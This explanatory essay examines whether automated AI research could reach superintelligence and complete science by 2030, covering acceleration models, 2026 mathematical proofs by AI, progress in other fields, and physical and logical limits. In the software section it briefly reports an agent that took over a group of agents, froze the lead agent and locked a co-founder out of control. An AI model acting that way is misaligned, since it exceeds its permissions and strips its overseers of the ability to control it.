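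The same problem arises if people must still do some research tasks. In Tadepalli's model, AI can do some share of the tasks, and people's work on the rest limits research output even if AI labour is unlimited. Under the model's central assumption about how well more work on one task can make up for less on another, output could rise at most about sixfold if AI can do half of the tasks, and about 370-fold if it can do 90%. If tasks cannot make up for each other at all, those limits fall to twofold and tenfold.

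An acceleration can therefore start before AI does everything, but it continues only if the human share of the work keeps shrinking quickly. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons and task lengths to estimate how quickly that share shrinks. In the central estimates, each doubling of the time horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work that people still do. That is more than three times as fast as a sustained acceleration requires.

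This estimate is probably too optimistic. It assumes that AI can do every task up to a certain length, but AI might be able to do a month of programming before it can make a short decision about which project to pursue. METR's tasks are also tidier than real research.

Tadepalli ran the model 200,000 times with different plausible inputs, and 49% of the runs produced an intelligence explosion. Tadepalli warns against reading this as a probability, since the inputs are uncertain and come from a period when people did most of the research. The model also leaves out the computing power needed for experiments, and including it would make an explosion less likely. None of the runs in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth led to an explosion, compared with 85% in the fastest fifth. Companies could therefore reduce much of the uncertainty by publishing how quickly their models are becoming cheaper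 to run at a fixed level of ability.

### From a Superhuman AI Researcher to superintelligence

Forecasters often estimate such gaps by taking the time people would need without AI and dividing it by how much AI speeds up the work. In a comment on the newsletter Interconnects, Greenblatt explains that *AI 2027* uses this method for an earlier step, from AI that can do all the coding to AI that can do all the research. People might need about five years for that step without AI. If AI made research five times as fast on average, it would take one year.

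For the step from a Superhuman AI Researcher to superintelligence, nobody knows how much software would have to improve. As an illustration, suppose it takes ten doublings, slightly more than the 700-fold gain since GPT-2. Suppose also that the first doubling takes two months, almost four times as fast as when efficiency triples each year. With $\beta$ at 0.5 and a fixed supply of chips, the model gives these times:

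| Strength of the feedback | *r* | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerates | 1.5 | 10 months |
| Stays at the same speed | 1 | 20 months |
| Fades slowly | 0.8 | 28 months |
| Held back by computing power | 0.32 | 6 years |

The last row uses the estimate based on OpenAI's staff and computing power, as reduced by Ho and Whitfill. The starting speed matters as much as $r$ does. If the first doubling took six months instead of two, all the times would triple.

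The supply of chips will not stay fixed. The world's stock of AI computing power has recently grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year, according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Growth at that rate would roughly cancel the first-year slowdown in the row where $r$ is 0.8. Epoch AI also considers accelerating growth likely if companies automate research and keep adding computing power, though it does not think the data strongly support an explosion from software alone.

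Lifland and colleagues expect a gap near the short end of the table. Kokotajlo's forecast of both milestones in 2027 leaves only months between them. This requires either strong feedback or a very fast start, as well as research that rarely has to wait for chips or training runs. Erdil, who thinks the process will probably fizzle out, would expect a gap closer to the bottom row, with AI researchers better than any human but still years away from superintelligence.

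Even if AI research kept accelerating, it might not produce superintelligence. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that help AI improve algorithms from the broad abilities that people use in most other work. Only the narrow abilities have to improve for the feedback to continue. AI could become extraordinarily good at making AI more efficient but still lack the data to improve as much in law or laboratory science. Or it might discover a way to learn from very few examples and improve quickly at everything, as Patel expects.

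If a Superhuman AI Researcher arrived at the end of 2027 and broad abilities kept pace, superintelligence would follow before 2030 in the top two rows of the table and in spring 2030 in the third row. In the bottom row, it would arrive at the end of 2033, or somewhat earlier with more chips.

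## Whether success in mathematics carries over to other fields

Automated AI research would lead to superintelligence only if skill at well-specified problems eventually carried over to everything else. AI has advanced furthest in mathematics, where it now solves problems that people had failed to solve for generations. Its performance in other fields is a test of how general that ability is.

### From the Olympiad to the Riemann hypothesis

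In July 2025, models from Google and OpenAI each scored 35 out of 42, enough for a gold medal, at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. A year earlier, Google DeepMind had needed systems built specially for theorem proving to reach silver, according to The Indian Express' *When machines do math*. Some mathematicians were still unimpressed. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* pointed out that contestants get nine hours, while a frontier research problem can take nine years.

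AI solved its first well-known research problem ten months later, and much harder ones soon followed.

| Announced in 2026 | Result | Who |
|---|---|---|
| May | Unit distance conjecture (1946) disproved | OpenAI |
| Summer | Jacobian conjecture (1939) disproved | Levent Alpöge with Anthropic's Claude |
| August | Ten long-standing problems solved or greatly advanced | OpenAI |
| 8 September | Navier–Stokes problem solved | OpenAI |
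| 26 October | Local smoothing conjecture (1991) proved | OpenAI |
| 20 November | Riemann hypothesis (1859) proved | Alpöge with Claude |
| 24 November | Exponent of matrix multiplication proved to be 9/4 | OpenAI |

These are only the best-known results. OpenAI released 706 significant ones at once in October, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*.

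According to the local smoothing conjecture, waves can focus very sharply, but only briefly, so at a typical moment the focusing is much weaker than in the worst case. Mathematicians proved it in two dimensions in 2019. IT之家's *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破* (2026) explains that OpenAI's model proved it in every dimension with the help of a newly constructed equation. Two other central conjectures of analysis follow from the local smoothing conjecture.

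The exponent of matrix multiplication describes how quickly the work of multiplying two large square tables of numbers grows with their size. Many researchers had expected it to be 2. Andreas Maier (November 2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, explains that the new proof fixes it at exactly 9/4, which means that multiplying two *n*-by-*n* tables takes about $n^{2.25}$ operations and no method can do substantially better.

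### How AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as air and water move. The Millennium Prize problem asks whether a smooth three-dimensional flow always stays smooth, or whether its speed can grow without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) shows that the speed can grow without limit. In the solution, a vortex spirals inwards and stretches into a thin strand, spinning ever faster while its total energy stays finite.

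OpenAI's staff began work on the problem on 1 September, after hearing a rumour that someone had solved two of the Millennium problems. They gave different versions of it to separate groups of AI agents. Some groups tried to prove that flows stay smooth, and others tried to prove the opposite. The staff also set an easier problem, about fluids without friction, which nearly 100 agents solved in about 50 hours.

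That success persuaded the staff to concentrate on Navier–Stokes. They moved agents over from the other Millennium problems, showed them the solution to the easier one, and used another AI tool to collect and share each group's most useful ideas. The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents working at once and produced a proof 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. One of OpenAI's researchers estimated the computing cost at several million dollars.

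The 88 hours do not include the years of human work behind the result. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Spain, had developed a way to stack infinitely many well-behaved flows so that the combination breaks down. By 2023 they had done this for frictionless fluids, but only by applying an irregular outside force, and the prize problem requires a smooth one. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that the AI work relied heavily on their strategy, which most specialists were not using. The AI's main contribution appears to have been making the force smooth, which was very hard, but people had already developed the approach that led to that step.

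### How Claude and Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is the conjecture that, apart from some simple exceptions, all the points where the zeta function equals zero lie on one line. The zeta function is closely tied to the prime numbers, and the hypothesis, if true, gives the tightest possible limit on how far the number of primes up to a given size can differ from mathematicians' estimates.

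Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked on the proof with Claude for about six weeks. In a note quoted by Mowshowitz in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, he writes that he chose the direction, combining two quite different ideas that worked in a simpler setting, and that Claude then "far outpaced" him. One obstacle was that the proof of a related result depends on multiplicity, the number of times a function is zero at the same point, and whole numbers have no obvious equivalent. Claude suggested imitating multiplicity with a chain of operations called theta lifts, using $\sqrt{X}$ steps to study the primes up to $X$ (a thousand steps for primes up to a million).

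The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files. A day later, the groups that maintain Lean and its main library confirmed that it was correct. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* reports that Alpöge does not yet understand all the arguments. Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten the proof to 76,000 lines, which should make it easier to understand.

Claude did more of the creative work here than OpenAI's agents seem to have done on Navier–Stokes. Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, found many familiar ideas in OpenAI's October proof of a weaker version of the hypothesis. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* reports that the full proof looked completely different to him at first glance.

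### Why mathematics came first

A model in training can attempt a problem thousands of times, and a computer can check whether each proof works. The company then adjusts the model to make successful attempts more likely. This feedback is cheap, reliable and practically unlimited, and requires no laboratory or human marker. No comparable feedback exists for a model learning to design drugs or argue court cases.

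Mathematics became easy to check only recently. In August 2025 the mathematician Pixton (2025) wrote that language models were most useful where people could easily verify their output, such as by running code, but that mathematical statements were hard to check. At the time, translating a difficult proof into Lean could take people months or years. Once AI could do it in hours, results throughout research mathematics could be checked quickly. Other fields could change in the same way if someone found a reliable automatic test for them.

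Three results that OpenAI announced together in October show how much it matters whether a computer can check a result. The company had Lean proofs of two of them within a day of finding the original arguments. The third, on whether the theories behind particle physics are mathematically consistent, went to a team of five experts led by the Nobel laureate David Gross. Even in mathematics, people must confirm that the statement in Lean means what they intended.

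Easy checking only partly explains AI's success in mathematics. The OpenAI model that disproved the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart, was a general-purpose model with no special training in mathematics. According to Thomas Bloom, a mathematician who studied the proof, a person would have needed four things to find it, namely serious time to spend on the problem, a willingness to bet that the famous mathematician who posed it was wrong, the idea of moving it into number theory, and knowledge of a specialised branch of that subject. Few people have all four. In The Decoder's *The first AI proof worthy of math's top journal landed*, Bloom credits the AI with "superhuman levels of patience" and familiarity with a vast range of techniques. Both would also be useful in law or medicine.

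Another early theory was that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples, single cases that prove a general claim false. The local smoothing conjecture and the Riemann hypothesis count against it, because both required proofs that something always holds. The theory looked reasonable in August, when Gowers (2026) observed in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* that AI had solved nearly all its most famous problems by finding counterexamples. A counterexample can be very hard to find but quick to confirm, as Schneier says of the Jacobian conjecture in *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics*.

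### Solving problems and asking questions

In *Mathematics is Much More than Proof*, Ord argues that choosing what to prove is at least as important as proving it. The possible statements that fit on one line of a journal outnumber the roughly $10^{80}$ particles in the observable universe. At a million proofs a second, a machine running until the last stars burn out, in roughly 100 trillion years, would prove only about $3 \times 10^{27}$ statements. Mathematicians therefore have to go almost directly to the few questions worth asking.

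Ord also measures the value of a question in bits. If a theorem takes 500 bits to write down, someone who asks whether it is true has already supplied 499 of them, and the answer adds only one. This shows that a good question contains a lot of information, but not that the question is hard to find. Bernhard Riemann stated his hypothesis in few words in 1859, and it took 167 years to find out whether he was right.

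His better point is that companies cannot train a model to ask interesting mathematical questions by rewarding it for them, because nobody has a good test of whether a question is interesting. Anthropic (2026) made the related point in a February research round-up that tests of AI will have to move from solving problems to generating questions. Questions that open up a new subject lack the clear test that applies to the many smaller questions within a long proof. In a proof, the prover must decide which intermediate results to aim for, and can judge them by whether they help to prove the final theorem.

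Ord considers opening new fields the most important work. Probability theory, for example, gave mathematicians questions that nobody could have stated before. He thinks someone could have explained the main ideas of nineteenth-century geometry, such as curved and higher-dimensional spaces, to Euclid in an afternoon, yet nobody thought of them for another two thousand years. Writing in August 2026, he allowed that AI might learn to do such work very quickly. The autumn's results suggest that AI can now invent new methods for old questions, but they do not show it opening a new field.

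Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, raised a different objection in the declaration that Tao (2026) posted as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accept that AI can solve major problems, but call solving them "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. In the past, a solution was a reliable sign that someone had had a new insight. Other mathematicians then discussed and simplified it for years, until students could learn it from a textbook. The medallists fear that AI will produce a flood of true-or-false answers without this process.

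Other mathematicians describe the same problem. Yuen, in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, found the key step of one of OpenAI's August proofs deep in the paper with no explanation, and says that the Lean version gave him no understanding of it. The blogger dynomight (2026), in *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days*, estimates that AI makes him about 50% more productive at mathematics, although it can often do hours of his work in minutes. A 50% gain means doing the same work in two-thirds of the time, so if the tasks he gives to AI now take almost no time, they used to take only about a third of his working time. Much of the rest is coming up with theorems, writing and reorganising, and he doubts he could give up understanding the result.

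Not everyone accepts the medallists' priorities. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (2026), Gowers, himself a Fields medallist, replies that mathematicians have always differed. Some seek understanding mainly because it helps them solve problems, while others solve problems mainly because it helps them understand. In *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind argues that the meaning of mathematical understanding keeps changing. Mathematicians already accept one famous classification whose proof runs to thousands of pages, too long for any one of them to absorb fully.

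For superintelligence, the more important argument is Patel's reply to Ord that AI research needs working results more than theory. If Patel is right, AI could start to advance AI research without being able to ask good questions. It would still have to gain that ability along the way, because superintelligence means being much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, including asking good questions.

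Ord's argument is decisive on complete science, because nobody can finish a subject by answering a list of questions if the most important ones are not on the list yet. The medallists' objection matters much more if "complete" means that people understand the science than if it means only that a machine holds the answers.

### Why mathematics is not nearly finished

The new results have also produced new questions. In October OpenAI refuted the exponential time hypothesis, a widely held belief that certain logic puzzles require computing that grows exponentially with their size. Hundreds of papers had used it to argue that other problems were hard too. Researchers now have to find out how much faster computers could solve each of those problems, and then look for methods that achieve it.

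Other answers were only partial. The new arrangement of points for the unit distance problem produces more unit distances than the old one, but still far fewer than the upper bound proved in 1984. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof uses an outside force on the fluid, so it does not by itself show what happens without one. Alpöge and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster announced a stronger result in November. Anthropic has proved that two classes of algebraic problems, VP and VNP, differ in difficulty, but this does not settle the more famous question of whether P equals NP.

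### Fields where answers are harder to check

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about the dangers of AI for decades, thinks the methods behind the Riemann proof should make AI very good at anything people can test conclusively, including AI research. *Understanding AI* raises the possibility that this ability doesn't extend far beyond mathematics and coding, so a model could solve the hardest problems in mathematics but struggle to plan a wedding. Evidence from 2026 gives some support to both views.

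AI has caught up with experts in forecasting faster than in almost any other field outside mathematics and coding. In September, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines, AFP reported. On a separate set of questions from May to August, ten professional forecasters beat the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie, according to Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. The gap had been 20 points in spring 2025. Forecasts take time to check, but they are easy to score once the outcome is known, and past questions supply many examples with known answers. A tie is still compatible with Narayanan and Kapoor's view of forecasting.

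**Driving.** Waymo's driverless cars give more than half a million rides a week. Fortune reported in November 2026 that the company had analysed more than 270 million driverless miles and found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers had. The cars can still fail in situations that most people handle easily. California barred them from freeways that month after several drove into a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo's success is weak evidence that success in mathematics carries over to driving, because the company built its system for driving and has worked on it since 2009. It suggests that AI can reach a high standard in the physical world through years of specialised work, which is slower than Patel expects.

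**Long software projects.** Automatic tests can check software only partly, since a program can pass them all and still be impossible to maintain. In March, METR's *Notes* reported that project maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests in a popular benchmark. Cognition, a coding company, has since built a benchmark, FrontierCode 2.0, that grades changes on whether a maintainer would accept them. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on it in November, the best result in Anthropic's comparison. The two benchmarks differ too much to show a rate of improvement, but both show a large gap between code that works and code that maintainers would accept.

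AI can still save a lot of time. Mowshowitz mentions Eli Tyre, who built software in two months with 70 hours of his own attention. Claude estimated that the same software would previously have taken at least 7,000 hours. That would be a hundredfold saving, although the estimate came from the model that did the work, and Tyre might never have paid $500,000 for the result. But at a company using many agents, one agent took over the group, froze the lead agent and locked a co-founder out of his main way of controlling them. Mistakes like this can undo other work, whereas a failed proof wastes only computing time.

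**Office work.** Many office jobs combine tasks that AI does very well with others that it does badly. Kelsey Piper, a journalist quoted by Mowshowitz, finds Google's latest models unbeatable at running an experiment and presenting a useful analysis. But AI is much weaker at using a computer by looking at the screen, according to METR's time-horizon measurements. Companies can sometimes create a substitute for human feedback. Colgate now asks AI-simulated customers about its products instead of surveying people, and it claims 90% accuracy. Mowshowitz expects this to work for any single question, but warns that a company that relies on it too heavily could end up with products that do well only in the simulation. The same risk arises whenever a model trains against an imperfect judge.

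**Writing.** Mowshowitz judged in late November that AI remains "remarkably bad" at writing. Piper has tried hard to get good detective fiction from the models and finds that they do better when she asks them to predict the next scene of an existing book than when she asks them to write one. She also reports large differences between models, with OpenAI's Astra well ahead. These are personal judgements, and others rate the same models more highly. This disagreement is part of the difficulty, because companies have no agreed score to train on. AI is much better at recognising style, where answers can be checked. When Claude Fable 5.2 gives at least a 25% chance that a particular person wrote a text, it is right 87% of the time.

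**Robotics.** The gap is probably widest in housework and other unfamiliar physical tasks. Practising these tasks millions of times is harder for a robot than practising proofs is for a model. Erdil expects laundry-folding robots in 2027, but even these would be far behind people at housework in general, since folding laundry is a single task that a company can practise in advance.

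## What could keep science unfinished even with superintelligence

Even if the doubts about 2030 turn out to be wrong and a superintelligence starts work on 1 January 2028, some questions would still be open at the end of 2029 only because they take more than two years to answer. More intelligence might shorten that time. Other questions would stay open however intelligent the machine was and however long it worked.

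Dario Amodei expects AI to bring decades of progress in biology within years, but he also gives a clear account of what would hold it back. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei lists five factors that limit the value of extra intelligence:

- Cells, animals and machines work at their own speed, so experiments on them take time.
- The data may not exist. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
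- Some systems are so complex or chaotic that even a very powerful AI could not predict them much better than people can today.
- Laws, ethics and habits restrict what anyone can do, as with the rules for clinical trials.
- Physical laws, such as the speed of light, are absolute.

Slow experiments, missing data and human rules mainly delay science, while chaos and physical laws limit what it can achieve. Amodei expects AI to get around many of the delays eventually, for example by inventing laboratory tests that replace animal experiments. But he thinks some minimum number of experiments will always have to happen one after another.

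That minimum can limit how much science gets done in two years. If each round of experiments takes $d$ months and depends on the last, 24 months allow at most $24/d$ rounds. That is about 52 rounds for two-week experiments on cells, four for six-month experiments on mice, and two for one-year trials in people. Running a million experiments at once tests more ideas in each round but doesn't add rounds.

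### Four projects that start in 2028

| Project | Usual schedule | Fast schedule | At the end of 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug with a large, quick effect | 10.5 years from first human trial to approval | About 1 year from start to finish | Possibly in use |
| Successor to the Large Hadron Collider | About 20 years from feasibility study to first collisions | 3 years for the tunnel alone | Still under construction |
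| Trial of a drug against age-related disease | 6 years | Shorter only with a reliable substitute measure | A third complete |
| Direct proof that people can live to 150 | At least 70 years | The same | Barely begun |

Drugs took an average of 10.5 years to go through human trials and regulatory review in the decade to 2020, according to the Biotechnology Innovation Organization, an American industry group. Small safety trials took 2.3 years, medium-sized trials 3.6, large trials 3.3 and regulatory review 1.3. Discovery and animal tests usually add several years before human trials begin.

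Amodei argues that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. A typical cancer drug adds a few months of life, and researchers need a huge trial to tell such a small benefit from chance. The number of patients needed is roughly proportional to $1/\delta^2$, where $\delta$ is the effect size, so a drug with ten times the effect needs about a hundredth as many patients. Regulators approved the first mRNA vaccines against Covid in nine months, and Amodei thinks a very effective drug could go from start to finish in about a year. At that pace, a superintelligence would have time for one failure and one success by the end of 2029, and could work on many diseases at once.

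Covid is a favourable example, though, because so many people were catching the virus that the trials could show a difference within months. Researchers testing a drug to prevent Alzheimer's disease have to wait until some of the untreated patients become ill. Even if the first candidate worked perfectly, nobody could show by the end of 2029 that it prevents dementia for ten years.

A particle collider takes even longer. The Large Hadron Collider sends protons around a 27-kilometre ring. CERN, the laboratory that runs it, published a feasibility study for a successor in 2025. The plan is to start digging a 91-kilometre tunnel in the early 2030s and produce the first collisions in the mid-to-late 2040s.

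A superintelligence might design a 91-kilometre collider in a day, but builders would still have to dig the tunnel. In the 1980s, three boring machines took about three years to dig most of the tunnel that the LHC now uses. At that rate, three machines would need ten years to dig 91 kilometres, and ten machines would need three. Engineers would then have to install thousands of magnets, and physicists would have to collect data. The LHC produced its first collisions in 2009, and physicists announced the discovery of the Higgs boson in 2012.

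Research on ageing is hard to speed up because it measures how long people live or stay healthy. The proposed TAME trial in the United States would give about 3,000 people aged 65 to 79 either the diabetes drug metformin or a placebo, and follow them for six years to see whether the drug delays age-related diseases. Direct proof that a treatment lets people live to 150, the lifespan Amodei suggests, would take 70 years even if everyone in the trial were already 80. Laboratory mice usually live for more than two years, so even a study that followed young mice until they died would run past 2029.

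Amodei therefore hopes for a reliable biomarker, a measurement that shows how fast a person is ageing. A superintelligence could start looking for one at once in existing data, such as UK Biobank, which has followed the health of half a million people recruited between 2006 and 2010. But a measurement that predicts death does not necessarily show whether a treatment works. People with high HDL cholesterol have fewer heart attacks, so Pfizer developed a drug that raised HDL. The company stopped the trial in 2006 because more patients died among those who took the drug than among those who didn't. Only long trials could rule out a similar mistake about ageing.

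### From a protein design to a treatment

AI has already shortened some of the work that comes before human trials. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* describes how, in November 2026, GPT-6.2 designed small proteins to attach to five medically important targets. The model wrote code that generated the proteins' shapes. Specialised biology models then proposed amino acid sequences that should fold into those shapes and helped choose which candidates to make.

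The laboratory tested 322 candidates, and 35 of them (10.9%) bound to their targets, according to Infobae's *OpenAI afirmó que GPT-6 diseñó proteínas que se unieron a cinco objetivos* (2026). One target accounted for 18 of the successes and another for only one. This is a useful success rate, because a laboratory can test many candidates at the same time. If all targets were equally easy, 26 designs would give about a 95% chance that at least one binds:

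$$1 - (1 - 0.109)^{26} \approx 0.95$$

Nearly nine in ten of these candidates did not bind, even though software had already picked them as promising, so the laboratory test was essential. The model did much better when it redesigned working antibodies, with 128 of 182 (70%) binding to their target. OpenAI acknowledges that an earlier study of RFdiffusion, a specialised design model, reported higher success rates than GPT-6.2 achieved with its new shapes, though such rates depend on how strictly researchers filter the candidates.

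UA.News' *OpenAI says 11% of its protein designs bound to targets* reports that some scientists suspect language models partly reproduce their training data instead of applying general rules of protein biology. OpenAI's best evidence against this is that its model proposed two very different sequences for the same new shape, and both showed signs of binding. The sequences differed at 44 positions.

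Binding is only an early step towards a treatment. A protein can bind to its target without changing what the target does, and even a protein that has the intended effect may be unsafe or break down too quickly in the body. The physician Anna Greka, whose essay Manyika introduces, argues that the slowest step in drug discovery is still finding the right target. A superintelligence might choose better targets and design proteins that nearly always bind. That would save many rounds of laboratory work, but human trials would take as long as they do now unless the drugs were also much more effective.

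### How far the delays could shrink

Better organisation can shorten some trials without any new science. In 2020 the British RECOVERY trial compared several Covid treatments at once with ordinary hospital care, and within about three months it showed that a steroid reduced deaths. A superintelligence could plan thousands of trials like this, but they would need enough willing patients, and they would be quick only for diseases where the outcome is clear within weeks, as it was for patients in hospital with Covid.

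Simulation could save more time, but a simulated patient is only as accurate as the measurements it is built from. Manyika writes that AI's advances in science have come mostly in fields with abundant data, while chaotic systems and fields with sparse data remain an "intractable frontier" for now. AI may also draw researchers away from those fields. Manyika describes an analysis of more than 40 million papers, which found that scientists who use AI publish three times as many papers, but that AI narrows the range of topics scientists collectively study.

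New instruments can supply missing data, but only after somebody builds them. In Noahpinion's *A conversation with Claude*, the model gives an example from fusion energy. Engineers need materials that can survive very fast neutrons, but the only good source of such neutrons would be a fusion reactor, and they need the materials to build one. A superintelligence might invent a compact neutron source, or a collider that fits in a much shorter tunnel. People or robots would still have to build either one, and testing whether a material lasts for years may take years.

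Together, these methods might bring a result forward from 2045 to the early 2030s, but that would still miss a deadline at the end of 2029.

### Whether ideas get harder to find

A superintelligence would also start with the problems that people found too hard. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measured how quickly research becomes more difficult. For each technology they calculated

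$$\text{research productivity} = \frac{\text{growth rate of the technology}}{\text{effective number of researchers}}$$

The best-known example in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Keeping up that pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The paper calculates this effective number of researchers by dividing total research spending by a researcher's typical wage, so it also reflects spending on equipment.

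Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* also reports their finding that yields of the main American crops grew by about 1.5% a year from 1969 to 2009, while research effort to raise them increased between 6-fold and 24-fold, depending on the crop. They also found that research effort across the American economy has increased 20-fold since the 1930s, but productivity now grows more slowly.

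Clancy's *Innovation gets (mostly) harder* reports a similar tendency among firms in Germany and China. In machine learning, Tamay Besiroglu found that computer vision progressed no faster with about ten times as many researchers. Wheat and cotton are exceptions, as their yields kept rising for long periods without any increase in research.

The best challenge is *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026). Bloom and colleagues infer the supply of ideas from growth, so they would count research that produced an excellent new seed as a failure if farmers never planted it. Fort and colleagues count the patents of all American firms over 45 years, and find that firms now get more patents for each unit of research spending. According to Asterisk, an earlier version of the paper found that firms were getting three times as many breakthrough patents per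 dollar as in 1977. (A breakthrough patent is one whose wording differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones.) Only the part of firms' growth that patents do not explain has declined.

Patents are an imperfect measure too, because a firm can split one invention into several patents. Weak demand is also an unlikely explanation for the chip figures, since manufacturers had no trouble selling denser chips. Clancy doubts that the corn figures can be explained by researchers turning to goals other than yield, because the share of research aimed at yield would have had to fall by 83–95%. Ideas probably get harder to find within an established technology, but new technologies may keep the overall supply of ideas steady.

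The rising difficulty of finding ideas would slow a superintelligence less than it might seem. *Where I have landed on “ideas getting harder to find”* points out that people also get better at finding ideas, so growth depends on whether their ability rises faster than the difficulty. In the chip figures, each doubling of density took about 14% more researchers than the one before. If AI suddenly multiplied research effort by 1,000 and progress sped up in proportion, the next doubling would take 18 hours instead of two years. Even with the rising difficulty, there would be time for about 37 doublings by the end of 2029.

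That is impossible. With so much research effort, the main obstacles would be slow experiments and physical limits, not diminishing returns in finding new ideas. A chip takes around three months to pass through a factory, so engineers could test only about eight generations in two years. The densest chips have roughly 300 million transistors per square millimetre, and a silicon surface has about 7 trillion atoms in the same area. After 15 more doublings, a flat chip would have less than one atom for each transistor.

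One line of research, such as work on chip density, can end while others continue. Noahpinion expects AI to add little in fields where people have already found most of what there is to know. Geographers, for example, do not expect to discover another continent, though they still have plenty to study.

### Limits that intelligence cannot remove

**Incompleteness.** Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that if a set of axioms is consistent, covers basic arithmetic and could be the output of a computer program, there are mathematical statements it can neither prove nor disprove. The continuum hypothesis is one such statement for the axioms most mathematicians use. It says that no infinite set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of points on a line. Gödel showed that the standard axioms cannot disprove it, and Paul Cohen showed in 1963 that they cannot prove it. Both results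 assume that the axioms are consistent.

No superintelligence will prove or disprove the statement from those axioms. It could propose a new axiom that settles the question, but mathematicians would have to decide whether to accept it, and the enlarged system would still leave other statements undecidable.

**Undecidability.** A problem is undecidable if no program can answer every case of it correctly. One example is the problem of telling whether an equation has a solution in whole numbers, positive or negative. Mathematicians found a solution to $x^3 + y^3 + z^3 = 42$ only in 2019, and each of its three numbers has 17 digits. A computer that tries every combination will eventually find a solution if there is one, but will search forever if there is none. In 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof that no program can tell, for every equation built from whole numbers and unknowns by addition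 and multiplication, whether such a search will succeed.

A superintelligence that runs on a computer is a program, so there must be equations that it gets wrong or never answers. Inventing new axioms would not help, because its method of inventing them is part of the program. Undecidability therefore means that it can never answer all mathematical questions, though this does not rule out answering any particular famous one, and AI solved several of those in 2026.

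**Computational irreducibility.** Wolfram's *Can AI Solve Science?* argues that computational irreducibility limits science. He regards every physical process as a computation, and thinks many processes are as sophisticated as any computer that tries to predict them. The computer then cannot skip to the result and has to work through every step.

To illustrate this, he trained a neural network on 32 million examples of a cellular automaton, a row of cells that change colour according to a simple rule. The network predicted simple patterns correctly but got the details of complicated ones wrong. This is weak evidence of a limit, because the network was small and a better one might have found a shortcut.

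Computer science gives firmer support, because mathematicians have proved that some problems have no fast solution. For instance, some problems that a computer can solve in about $n^3$ steps cannot be solved by any program in $n^2$ steps. It is still a conjecture that natural processes are often like this. If Wolfram is right, irreducibility rules out quick predictions of some systems, but scientists could still know the rules and run the full simulation on a large enough computer. Wolfram also says that every irreducible system has infinitely many aspects that do allow shortcuts, and he expects there will always be more to discover.

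**Chaos.** In a chaotic system, tiny errors in measurement grow exponentially. Errors in the positions of the inner planets grow about tenfold every ten million years. If $\delta$ is the error today and $\Delta$ is the largest error that still leaves a forecast useful, the forecast lasts for about

$$t = 10 \, \log_{10} \frac{\Delta}{\delta} \ \text{million years}$$

An error of 15 metres in the Earth's initial position grows to 150 million kilometres, the distance to the Sun, in a forecast 100 million years ahead. Measuring the position a thousand times more precisely would extend the forecast by only 30 million years. Chaos therefore rules out detailed forecasts of the distant future, but scientists can still learn the laws and predict averages. Meteorologists know that next July will be warmer than next January in London, although they cannot say which days it will rain.

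**Lost and unobservable evidence.** Sophocles wrote about 120 plays, and only seven survive complete. A superintelligence could write a convincing version of a lost one, but scholars would have nothing to check it against. Some evidence that seems lost is only hard to read, and AI has already helped scholars read scrolls charred by the eruption of Vesuvius in AD 79. Other evidence is permanently out of reach. The light that left Egypt while workers were building the Great Pyramid is now about 4,500 light years away, and nothing can catch up with it. Missing evidence rules out certainty about many particular events, but not about the general laws behind them.

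None of these limits prevents physicists from finding a final theory of fundamental physics. Physicists could know every fundamental law without being able to work out everything that follows from those laws. In the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to their neighbours, the complete laws fit into a few sentences, yet no program can determine for every starting pattern whether all the cells will eventually die. Gödel's theorem restricts what people can deduce from a set of laws but doesn't stop them from writing the laws down, although Stephen Hawking suggested in a 2002 lecture that it might make a final theory impossible.

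Checking a final theory may be harder than writing it. Physicists expect gravity to show strong quantum effects at energies around $10^{15}$ times the LHC's, but the LHC's proposed successor would eventually reach only about seven times its energy. A superintelligence might guess the right theory from existing data, but it would struggle to show that no rival theory fits those data equally well.

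### Whether "complete" could mean every important question

Someone who expects AI to complete science could define "complete" as having an answer to every important question, which would leave out unsolvable equations with no use. Wolfram considers a similar idea, in which people study only the things that allow shortcuts. He doubts it would work, because natural events often determine which questions people need to answer. A city on a fault line needs to know when the next earthquake will come, whether or not there is a shortcut to predicting it.

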